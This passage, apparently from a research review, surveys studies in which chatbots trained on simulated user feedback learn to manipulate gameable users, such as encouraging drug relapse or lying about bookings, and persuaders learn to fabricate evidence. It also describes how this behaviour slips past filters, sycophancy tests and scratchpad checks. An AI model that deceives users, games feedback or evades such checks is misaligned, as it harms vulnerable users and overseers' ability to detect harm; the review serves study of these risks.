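In the experiments above, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their positive feedback. This is hard to believe for therapy, where many people would prefer an honest answer, so the researchers also trained chatbots on a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Gameable therapy users had a background note suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them. The others had a note suggesting that they were independent, and they rewarded the chatbot for telling them to stop.

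When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users fared about as badly as when they made up a larger share. In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. A large company could collect many examples from a very small minority of users.

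One comparison used two copies of a simulated restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. The copies differed only in their character traits, with one described as dependent. A chatbot trained on a mix of users, 10% of them gameable, told the dependent copy to take a small hit and suggested exercise or meditation to the other.

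Perhaps the word "gullible" gave the game away. To check, Williams and colleagues tried other cues in populations that were half gameable:

- **Favourite colour:** gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. A description of someone as gullible may have made the model more careful at first.
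- **Subtle differences in the opening message:** the chatbot struggled to tell users apart with one turn but had no trouble with two.
- **Identical openings:** only the conversation itself could reveal the user's type. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

When all the simulated users opened the conversation the same way, the chatbot still learned harmful behavior but often targeted the wrong ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender also used early responses to tell users apart.

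### What changes in these users?

Very little about these users can change during a conversation. A user's gameability is fixed before the first message. The therapy and political conversations end after one reply, so those users have no time to develop new preferences. The booking user can come to believe falsely that a ticket exists, but wants the same thing throughout.

Of the simulated settings, action advice comes closest to modeling a user who changes. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini rates from 1 to 5 how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program draws the user's decision at random with a probability based on that rating. (The printed formula would give even a user rated 1 a 73% chance of going ahead, so it probably omits a rescaling step.) A user who goes ahead has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot gains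 by changing what the user does and how the user feels afterwards. In a DR-MDP, that mood would be part of θ. But the user model doesn't specify how smoking one cigarette affects the desire for the next.

Williams and colleagues distinguish "feedback gaming", their term for this behaviour, from "feedback tampering", which refers to deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. Their experiments show a chatbot finding and exploiting weaknesses that users already have, rather than learning to create new ones.

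### Attempts to prevent and detect the behaviour

Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples, but none was clearly best.

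In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the destination. This is harder to catch than a fake ticket, which a traveller will eventually discover, because a user who stayed home may never suspect anything. The judge missed much of this even though it had been told that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding it was an example of deception.

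In therapy talk and political questions, the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers suggest in their post that it may have extrapolated. If slightly more indulgent replies keep scoring higher than slightly less indulgent ones, a model can learn to be increasingly indulgent, even past the point where the judge would object. In that case, removing every harmful example would not be enough to prevent harmful behavior.

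Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often changed little even when all users were gameable, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, they matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, and one of the researchers guessed in the comments on the post that adding those cues would make the scores much worse. An auditor who doesn't know which cues matter would need access to the conversations used in training.

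Reading the chatbot's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers asked trained models to think in a hidden scratchpad before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme prompt, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, but the chatbot advised against taking it in only one of 20 attempts.

### Is the feedback realistic?

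One objection is that the researchers wrote the users to reward bad behaviour, and real people don't rate chatbots like this. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback doesn't represent users in general, and that it is unrealistic for a booking tool always to fail and for harmful choices always to turn out pleasantly. They reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give such feedback, since 2% was enough.

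This reply is strongest for therapy talk, the only setting in which the researchers tested a mixed population. It also depends on the minority being fairly consistent. Gameable users in the simulation are always instructed to reward encouragement, but a real person who wants permission to drink on Friday might resent the chatbot on Saturday for giving it. But a thumbs-up button usually records only what the person thought on Friday, which supports the researchers' case.

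Evidence from deployed chatbots supports a milder version of the concern, in which real users' approval can reward flattery, a much less serious harm than encouraging someone to relapse. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. The team used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) does train on real feedback, using "Love" reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, but combines it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

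### Newer models and longer conversations

The most direct follow-up found that larger models are safer in some settings and more harmful in others. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the four settings, leaving out booking help. Half of the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model became towards gameable users than towards the rest, and compared this gap with model size:

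| Setting | Rank correlation between size and the harm gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

The political result depends heavily on one or two models, but the other two results are robust. To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from doing worse. When the researchers also described the vulnerable users' traits explicitly and removed differences in writing style, the pattern approached the one in therapy talk. Larger models seem better at heeding explicit warnings, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that they want validation.

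Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, so size alone doesn't protect users. The training method may also have limited the harm. It compares five replies to the same user, so it can only reinforce what the model already tends to say to that person. Williams and colleagues' version of KTO picks extremes from a much larger pool, where a rare harmful reply is more likely to be selected.

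This follow-up has its own weaknesses. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. When another language model was asked to rate replies as the same users would, it came within one point of the original rating only 12% of the time, though the two models' rankings agreed moderately well, and rankings matter more than exact ratings for this kind of training. Eshuijs and colleagues also reduced action advice to a single reply and gave gameable users a fixed wish for encouragement. These changes removed the only user whose state had changed during the conversation.

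In the original study, Williams and colleagues also trained on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the result doesn't show that longer conversations are safer.

By 2025, training chatbots over ten-turn conversations could work. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project to make chatbots more empathetic, a language model updates the simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, after every reply. The chatbot's reward is the score at the end of the conversation. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with the same kind of simulated user, although one version of the training collapsed partway through.

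The trained models praised users more and showed more empathy, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as genuine empathy, and they may well be right. But the reward can't distinguish a user whose situation has improved from one who has only heard something pleasant, and they report no test for manipulation. Their simulator would suit such a test if a researcher added users whose approval can be won by manipulation and a measure of welfare separate from mood.

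The reward can also be designed to reduce deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tracks a simulated listener's beliefs at every turn, such as a buyer's beliefs about a house, and compares them with the facts. Training with a reward that penalizes deception reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. This comparison with the facts is easier for beliefs about a house than for tastes, because details such as whether the house has a garage can be checked.

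Newer models still flatter simulated users in long conversations, even without this kind of training. *FIGS* (2026) tested three assistants, each with three models playing the user. Across the three user models, sycophancy rates were 38–42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 67–72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 57–64% for GLM 5.3. The choice of user model therefore had little effect on sycophancy, but failure rates on the benchmark's other measure rose steeply when stronger models played the user.

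Rates can be stable across simulators even if none of the simulators resembles a person. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users are more sycophantic than the chatbots they talk to, while real users are less sycophantic than the chatbots. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so in its next reply, but in conversations with real users, each side's sycophancy reinforced the other's. Simulated training conversations could therefore lack the escalating sycophancy that occurs with real users.

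## What happens when agents are trained to persuade simulated people?

The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to please users, most of whom wanted the same things at the end of a conversation as at the start. Other researchers train an agent, the persuader, to change what someone else, the persuadee, believes or does. These experiments show which methods a persuader learns when it practises on a simulated person, but they can't show whether a system would seek influence unprompted, because influence is the stated goal.

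### Persuading without a simulator

In 2020, the main obstacle to training agents on simulated people was building the simulated people. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted to train a system to raise money for the charity Save the Children. They decided against simulating donors, because a simulated donor with varied reactions would be as hard to build as the system itself.

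They used 1,017 recorded conversations instead, in which one person asked another to donate. At each point in a conversation, the model wrote several possible replies. The human persuader's actual reply earned the most reward, replies containing a persuasion strategy earned less, and repetitive or contradictory ones earned the least. The conversation then continued with the human's reply, so the training data included no reactions to the model's own replies. An expert also marked acceptable replies in ten conversations with the system, and a second model learned to imitate these choices.

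Each version of the system then talked to 50 real people. The full system raised an average of $0.53 per person, and 61% of people donated, compared with $0.33 and 50% for an earlier model. A version with the expert's guidance but no reinforcement learning raised $0.62 per person, and 72% donated, so the expert's three hours of work probably mattered more than the reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness, but they acknowledge an inaccurate statement in one of their sample conversations.

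### Rewarding each shift in agreement

Language models later made it much easier to simulate a persuadee. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, use one language model to persuade another on controversial topics. Each turn has four steps:

1. The persuader receives the claim it must defend, the conversation so far, three likely objections and an estimate of how strongly the persuadee holds each one.
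2. It writes a short argument.
3. The persuadee replies.
4. Outside the conversation, the program asks the persuadee how far it agrees with the claim and with the opposite claim, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the agreement score combines the two answers:

0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8.

When an argument raises agreement, the reward is the share of the remaining gap to full agreement that it closed. A persuadee who answers 1 for the claim and 3 for its opposite has a score of 0.25. Raising the first answer to 2 brings the score to 0.375, which closes a sixth of the gap, so the reward is 0.17. For the same increase from 0.75 to 0.875, the reward is 0.5. When agreement falls, the program divides the drop by the previous score, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.125 brings a penalty of 0.5. With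 a persuadee as sceptical as the one at 0.25, an argument that could raise or lower the score by 0.125 is worth trying only if it is more than three times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

Han and colleagues found it difficult to train on whole conversations, so they split each one into single-turn problems. The resulting policy is myopic, since training doesn't reward it for setting up a later argument.

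The persuader lists the likely objections. A small separate network, trained on the persuadee's answers in earlier conversations, estimates how strongly the persuadee agrees with each one. In a debate about abolishing the US vice presidency, for example, it might estimate that the persuadee strongly agrees that the country needs a successor ready, but only moderately agrees that the Senate needs someone to break ties. The persuader can then concentrate on the objection about the Senate.

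The table gives the average rise in agreement after three arguments, in percentage points, across three persuadee models and three collections of topics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitating its own successful conversations | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.6 | 21.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with objections (ToMAP) | 17.5 | 24.4 |

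GPT-4o scored 12.5 points and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 17.0. Giving the untrained Qwen model the same information about objections didn't help, so the model had to learn how to use that information. In conversations with ten arguments, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped making progress after a few turns, while the ToMAP version kept gaining and finished 10.6 points ahead.

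Training a persuader against one model doesn't always make it better at persuading another. The Qwen persuader trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than the untrained one against Phi-4, which wasn't used in training. But in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small persuader against one model and found that it also improved against two others.

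According to GPT-4o's labels, the ToMAP persuader sought common ground, conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, and relied less on rhetoric. That sounds more like good arguing than manipulation, but nobody checked whether the arguments were true, and the reward didn't depend on their truth.

The persuadee's agreement changes from turn to turn, but it is only the answer a language model gives after rereading the transcript. Human experts who read 100 transcripts and guessed the persuadee's final attitude matched its own answer 78% of the time. This shows that the answers fit the conversation, but not that the arguments would have persuaded a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgements of persuasion and human outcomes.

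*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures belief more directly. Its persuadee has built-in psychological mechanisms, and after each reply the program probes the probabilities inside the persuadee's language model. The change in these probabilities is the reward, so the persuader can be rewarded for an argument even if the persuadee's visible reply hardly changes.

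### Choosing a strategy for a personality

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) again uses the fundraising task, with a simulated persuadee played by the language model Mistral-7B. A conversation lasts up to ten turns. Before speaking, the persuader picks one of 27 strategies, such as praising the user or appealing to the charity's credibility. A search program then looks for a suitable sentence in the recorded human conversations, and a language model writes one if nothing fits.

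The persuader chooses based on the conversation and a guess at the persuadee's personality, which it updates after every exchange. The guess consists of 81 numbers, derived from 32 facts that researchers collected about each person in the recorded conversations. Twenty-five of these are numerical, and a program turns each of the other seven into eight numbers. The simulated persuadee has no fixed personality, so nobody can check whether the guess is right.

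The reward is

0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind.

A change of mind means agreeing to donate and then not donating, or declining and then donating. The paper's printed formula mistakenly uses the symbol for a change of mind to represent agreement as well. The penalty discourages the persuader from pushing for hasty agreement, but it would also reward a persuader for making it hard for people to reconsider.

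Three small networks predicted the outcomes of 240 simulated conversations per system from the text of each conversation. According to these predictions, persuaders that used the personality guess generally earned more reward, and the penalty reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations. On real conversations, however, the donation network explained 16% of the variation in outcomes, the change-of-mind network 6%, and the agreement network about 1%, which is not distinguishable from zero. A persuader could therefore raise its score considerably without making anyone more likely to donate.

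The simulated persuadee is also unreliable. In the paper's sample conversation, it takes on the persuader's role and asks whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today". Zeng and colleagues didn't run tests with real people or measure truthfulness.

### Persuasion as one skill among several

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes persuasion among its eight environments for training and testing assistants. In the persuasion environment, the simulated user holds an opposing view, and the assistant scores points as the user's attitude changes. A language model writes the user's replies, and the environment tracks progress.

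The researchers trained assistants with Qwen3-32B playing the user, then tested them with GPT-4o as the user. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's persuasion score from 0.40 to between 0.45 and 0.58, depending on how the researchers distributed the reward across turns. The trained models also outscored GPT-4o, which scored 0.38 as a persuader. That lead is weak evidence that training helps, because GPT-4o-mini and an untrained 14-billion-parameter model both scored 0.53, as high as most of the trained models.

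Real people took part only in two guessing games. The assistants did better with them than with simulated users because the people gave more helpful hints. People have less reason to help an assistant that is trying to change their minds.

### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for an audience's approval. A model writes two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then plays 20 people with different biographies, who each choose between the messages. The model trains on the message that the majority prefers. In a second version, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

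GPT-4o then checked 1,024 messages per task against the original product description, biography or article. The table shows results for the second version of the training, with win rates against the same model before training.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
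| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The sales and election figures in the paper's abstract combine results from different models or training methods, so they don't match these rows.)

Truthfulness fell in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. Among Llama's sales pitches, only about three more were misleading.

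The simulated audience saw the messages but not the sources, so it had little chance to penalize a message for a false detail. El and Zou suggest that real people might penalize such messages because they can draw on outside knowledge.

The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still became more common on average, but false election claims didn't, and false social media posts became less common in three of four cases. The researchers repeated the checking three times but don't report repeating the training, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

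Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is very close to the simulated result, so the pitches' greater appeal carried over to people. The test didn't show whether the false claims contributed to that appeal. It also didn't measure changes in belief, and the simulated audience has no beliefs that could change, since each member makes a single choice.

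### When belief shift is the whole reward

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, a setting in which lies are easier to identify. The persuader plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence it cites that isn't on the list counts as fabricated. A larger language model plays a juror who can't see the list and reports a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward is the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

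With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter persuader, and from 37 to 86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained persuaders also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings outside their training.

The juror was instructed to follow Bayes' rule, but its final belief averaged about 96%. A judge like Kamenica and Gentzkow's would still have averaged 10%, so this juror must have started too low, trusted the prosecutor too much, or both. Its weakness resembles that of Chandra and colleagues' naive user, except that here the persuader learned to exploit it.

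Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When asked whether fabricated claims were true, later versions of the persuaders accepted more of them than earlier versions did. Extra training made the persuaders almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Listing the forbidden strategies in the instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued.

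Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy cut the use of these strategies by more than half, but the persuaders then improved much less at persuasion. Adding examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model gave a better balance between persuading and avoiding forbidden strategies. The same language model detected forbidden strategies in both training and the final evaluation, so part of the reduction may come from wording that it fails to recognise.

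### Why success alone doesn't show manipulation

Suppose a buyer is 20% confident that a house has a garage, and the seller's message raises this to 90%. A belief-shift reward gives the seller 0.7 whether or not the garage exists. A higher success rate could therefore come from lying better or from communicating the truth better.

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 simulated trials, allowing for the strength of each case and differences between models and instructions. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with large shifts in belief, but logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts. In El and Zou's social media task, Llama became more successful and more truthful.

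Counting forbidden strategies is also an imperfect way to measure manipulation. Wei and colleagues' category of "belief coercion" includes telling the juror what decision to reach, which is an ordinary part of a prosecutor's job. Fabricated evidence is a much clearer sign of manipulation, but checking only for it would miss a persuader that misleads by selecting true facts.

Most of these studies didn't collect the information needed to separate good persuasion from manipulation:

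| Set-up | What changes in the persuadee | Truthfulness measured? | People tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising from recorded conversations | Nothing, the records are fixed | No | Yes |
| Debates with predicted objections | Stated agreement, based on the transcript | No | Only as readers of transcripts |
| Fundraising with predicted personality | Only the transcript | No | No |
| UserRL's persuasion environment | Attitude, as scored by the environment | No | Not on persuasion |
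| Competing messages | Nothing, each person makes one choice | Yes | Yes, on sales pitches |
| Old Bailey trials | Stated probability, based on the transcript | Yes | No |

The Old Bailey setting would allow a more direct test. After the prosecutor's last argument, a researcher could show the juror the full list of evidence, ask for a new probability, and compare it with that of a second juror who saw only the list. If the first juror's probability fell to match the second's, the extra persuasion had depended on what the prosecutor hid or made up. If it stayed higher, the prosecutor might have pointed out a real connection in the evidence, or the juror might have failed to discard a false claim. Someone would have to read the arguments to find out which.

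## Do language models playing users change their minds as people do?

A persuader trained on a simulated person, such as the juror in the Old Bailey trials, learns what persuades a language model, which may not be what persuades a real person. A simulated user can resemble a person in how it sounds, in what it believes at the end of a conversation, or in how it comes to that belief.

A simulated user that resembles people in one way may differ from them in others. Suppose a person's belief in a claim jumps from 40% to 75% after the first message, then drifts back to 60% over the next three. A simulated user who starts at 40% and climbs five points after each of the four messages also ends at 60%. Surveys before and after the conversation would give the same results for both. But an AI system trying to raise belief in the claim would do best to open strongly and then stop with the person,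 and to keep going with the simulated user.

If a simulated user is too easily influenced, a manipulation test will raise false alarms, because the system earns reward for influence that would fail on real people. The test will miss real risks if the user is too hard to influence, because the system tries manipulation, gains nothing and learns to stop.

### Ending at the same belief

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, then gave their opinions again on the same five-point scale. Six language models each played every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality traits and starting opinion, and read the same comments.

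Five of the six models showed no significant bias in their final opinions, but a model can be unbiased on average and still be wrong about individuals. GPT-5-Mini's errors almost cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.01 points, although its typical answer was 0.82 points away from the real person's. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64 points.

People were also much more likely than the models to keep their opinion, but those who changed it moved further. The models made many small changes and favoured neutral positions. A system that nudges simulated users like these would get a little reward from almost every argument, while most real people would give it none. These simulated users would also under-represent people who change their minds a lot, whom a manipulative system would gain most by finding.

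None of the models could work out people's starting opinions from their demographics and personality, and without the real starting opinions they also got the final opinions wrong. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where each round begins from the opinions the last round produced. In a long test, even a simulated user who starts from a real person's opinion may soon hold opinions from which the model no longer updates realistically.

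In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, a study of peer influence, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models play 341 participants from an earlier experiment. The participants had rated a statement about immigration or oil and fuel and then seen other people's ratings. The models changed their ratings more than the participants had, and 11 of the 12 followed their peers more closely. The correlation between how far a rating was from the peers' ratings and how much it changed was 0.32 for the participants and 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. Whether a simulated user changed its rating was only weakly related to whether the real participant had.

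Chatbots are also easily swayed when they aren't playing a role. In the debates in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions by only 0.12 points more than reading fixed statements did, which was not statistically significant. The chatbots' stated positions moved by 1.2 points. For group discussions, researchers can compare role-playing models with the real people in *DEBATE* (2025), which provides their conversations and their opinions before and after.

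### Recording belief after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a platform called PersuasionTrace to track beliefs during a conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, usually in four messages, and participants rated the claim again after each one. GPT-5's instructions allowed it to lie.

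The study includes 255 conversations. Some people discussed a standard debating topic, some discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and some spoke aloud instead of typing. All three groups moved further towards GPT-5's side than a control group that chatted about something unrelated, although the control group had only nine people.

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns in how people's opinions changed during 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid. In 44 of them, the person's opinion barely changed, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other 40, it ended about 44 points closer, typically after shifting a lot early on and then moving partway back.

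The researchers set their algorithm to find two groups, so it would have found two in any data. They also say that total movement largely drives the split. Asking for a rating after every message may also make people's answers steadier. But the average shift of about 23 points clearly describes neither group. If every simulated user moved by 23 points, the average would be accurate, but a system would gain nothing by learning to recognise the people it could move. The therapy experiments showed that a chatbot can learn to recognise such people when only 2% of users reward it.

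### A persuadee with a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with probabilities for how they affect one another. Believing that short videos reduce attention spans, for instance, makes someone more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. For each of 27 claims, one language model proposed four related beliefs and the links between them, and another estimated how likely each combination of beliefs was. The structure therefore comes from language models, not surveys of people.

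The persuadee handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It rates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. The program updates the network with a fixed equation.
3. A language model writes the persuadee's reply, based on the updated beliefs.

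If a claim's support score p is above 0.5, the program multiplies the odds of the related belief by

1 + f × 2(p − 0.5).

The force f depends on how relevant the claim is and how well its style suits the persuadee, who responds to only one of logic, emotion and credibility. If p is below 0.5, the claim works against the persuader by lowering the odds in a similar way.

Suppose p is 0.9 and f is 0.5, so the odds of a related belief rise by a factor of 1.4, from a probability of 30% to 37.5%. If the persuadee considers the main claim 80% likely when the related belief is true and 40% likely when it is false, her belief in the main claim rises only from 52% to 55%. The network therefore limits how far a single point can move her.

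Despite its name, the program differs from Chandra and colleagues' ideal reasoner because it bases the size of each update on a language model's rating of the rhetoric, not on the probability of the evidence. A false but well-suited claim can therefore be as effective as a true one. The equations also move a belief back mainly when the program rates a claim as working against the persuader, so it is hard to see how they would reproduce the partial return that many people showed.

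Moore and colleagues compared the network persuadee with two prompted language models. The first was told to play the person. The second also had a description of the network in its prompt, but not the update step.

| Measure | Network | Prompted | Prompted, with network described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 (people: 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Replay error (people: 0.1507) | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 |
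| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement with a naive persuader | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |

GPT-5.4 judged human-likeness from the transcripts and belief ratings. A smaller model from the same family wrote the network persuadee's replies. The scores show that the network persuadee's conversations looked plausible to a language model, which is weaker evidence than human judgement would be.

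To measure the replay error, the researchers started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs and compared the result with people who had started from a similar position. All three simulators had a lower error than the human reference, but that doesn't prove they are realistic. People vary, so a simulator that always gives a typical answer can match a given person more closely than another person would. Moore and colleagues treat the small differences between simulators as a pilot result. The replay error also uses only beliefs before and after the conversation, so the language model's judgement is the main evidence that the network's beliefs change during the conversation as a person's would.

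#### Persuasion by repetition

The naive persuader offers no argument and just states at every turn that the claim is true, or that it is false. On average, the two prompted persuadees moved 7.6 and 9.8 points further in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network persuadee moved 6.9 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, a prompted persuadee moved 0.3 points in response to GPT-5 and 89 points in response to the bare assertion.

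The choice of persuadee changes which systems look dangerous. Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the naive one and five recent language models. The naive one came second with the ordinary prompted persuadee, first with the one that had the network in its prompt, and last with the network persuadee. A persuader trained against a prompted language model, as most of those in the previous section were, might learn to rely on repetition. Its high score would then be a false alarm. A skilled manipulator would also have little reason to show its skill on a test where repetition scores so well.

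The researchers tried the naive persuader only on simulators and assume that people would resist it, which is reasonable for a four-message debate with a stranger. The network's resistance probably also comes partly from its design, since a bare assertion gives the program little to rate as evidence.

A simulated user can also be biased toward one side of a political question. A language model prompted to play the persuadee, with the network in its prompt, moved by 92 points when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the vote, but didn't move at all when GPT-5 argued the opposite from a mirrored starting point. In a manipulation test, this bias in the simulated user could make the system being tested look as if it had learned to push one political side.

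### Being moved by the same arguments

On r/changemyview, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, from August 2026, uses these awards as a record of what persuaded real people. Its dataset contains 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair respond to the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

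The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.18, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Another person would probably also make many mistakes, because one post reveals little about its author. The direction of the errors is more useful than their rate, and it fell into three patterns. The percentages below are derived from the published error rates and the fact that half the replies earned a delta.

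| Pattern | Example | Successful replies rejected | Unsuccessful replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | GLM-4.7 | 62% | 27% |
| Receptive | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 75% |
| Neutral | MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | 44% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B were also resistant, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B were receptive. Receptive simulated users could make a system appear manipulative even if its arguments don't move people, while resistant ones could make it appear safe even if they do. MiniMax-M2.5 was neutral because its errors balanced out, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 58.5% of replies, so a policy trained on it would learn partly from noise.

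The models agreed with each other more than with people, so using several models as a cross-check is less reassuring than it sounds. A small change to the instructions can also reverse the result. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became resistant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from rejecting 16% of successful replies to 76%.

People and models also differed in which features of a reply persuaded them. Both were more receptive to longer replies and replies with links, but people were more receptive to replies that brought in new material or sounded confident, and models to replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies changed 42% of people's minds but only 24% of the models', although just 1% of replies were purely emotional. Replies that combined appeals to credibility with other appeals worked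 better on the models than on people. In Moore and colleagues' exploratory analysis of 32 people, conversations in which GPT-5 did more to build up its own credibility changed minds less. A persuader that practises on language models may therefore learn to invent credentials and neglect emotional pressure. If so, a test with simulated users would exaggerate the danger of invented credentials and miss the danger of emotional pressure.

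#### Setting open-mindedness by instruction

Some designers tell a simulated user how open-minded to be. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave language models a "belief box" (a list of beliefs in the prompt, with a strength for each) and an open-mindedness level from 1 to 5. Models given higher levels changed their minds more often.

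But the same setting affects different models differently. At level 5, after a four-round debate on professional ethics with one opponent, GPT-4o-mini never gave up its belief, while Llama 3.3 gave it up in 15% of cases and Phi-4 in 35%. Scores on a personality questionnaire didn't predict this, since Llama scored 71 out of 100 for open-mindedness at that level and Phi-4 only 56. Bilgin and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so their results don't show which setting, if any, corresponds to a real person. Researchers who use such a dial in a manipulation test should report results across its whole range, because the same system could look harmless at one setting and dangerous at another.

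### Users in ordinary conversations

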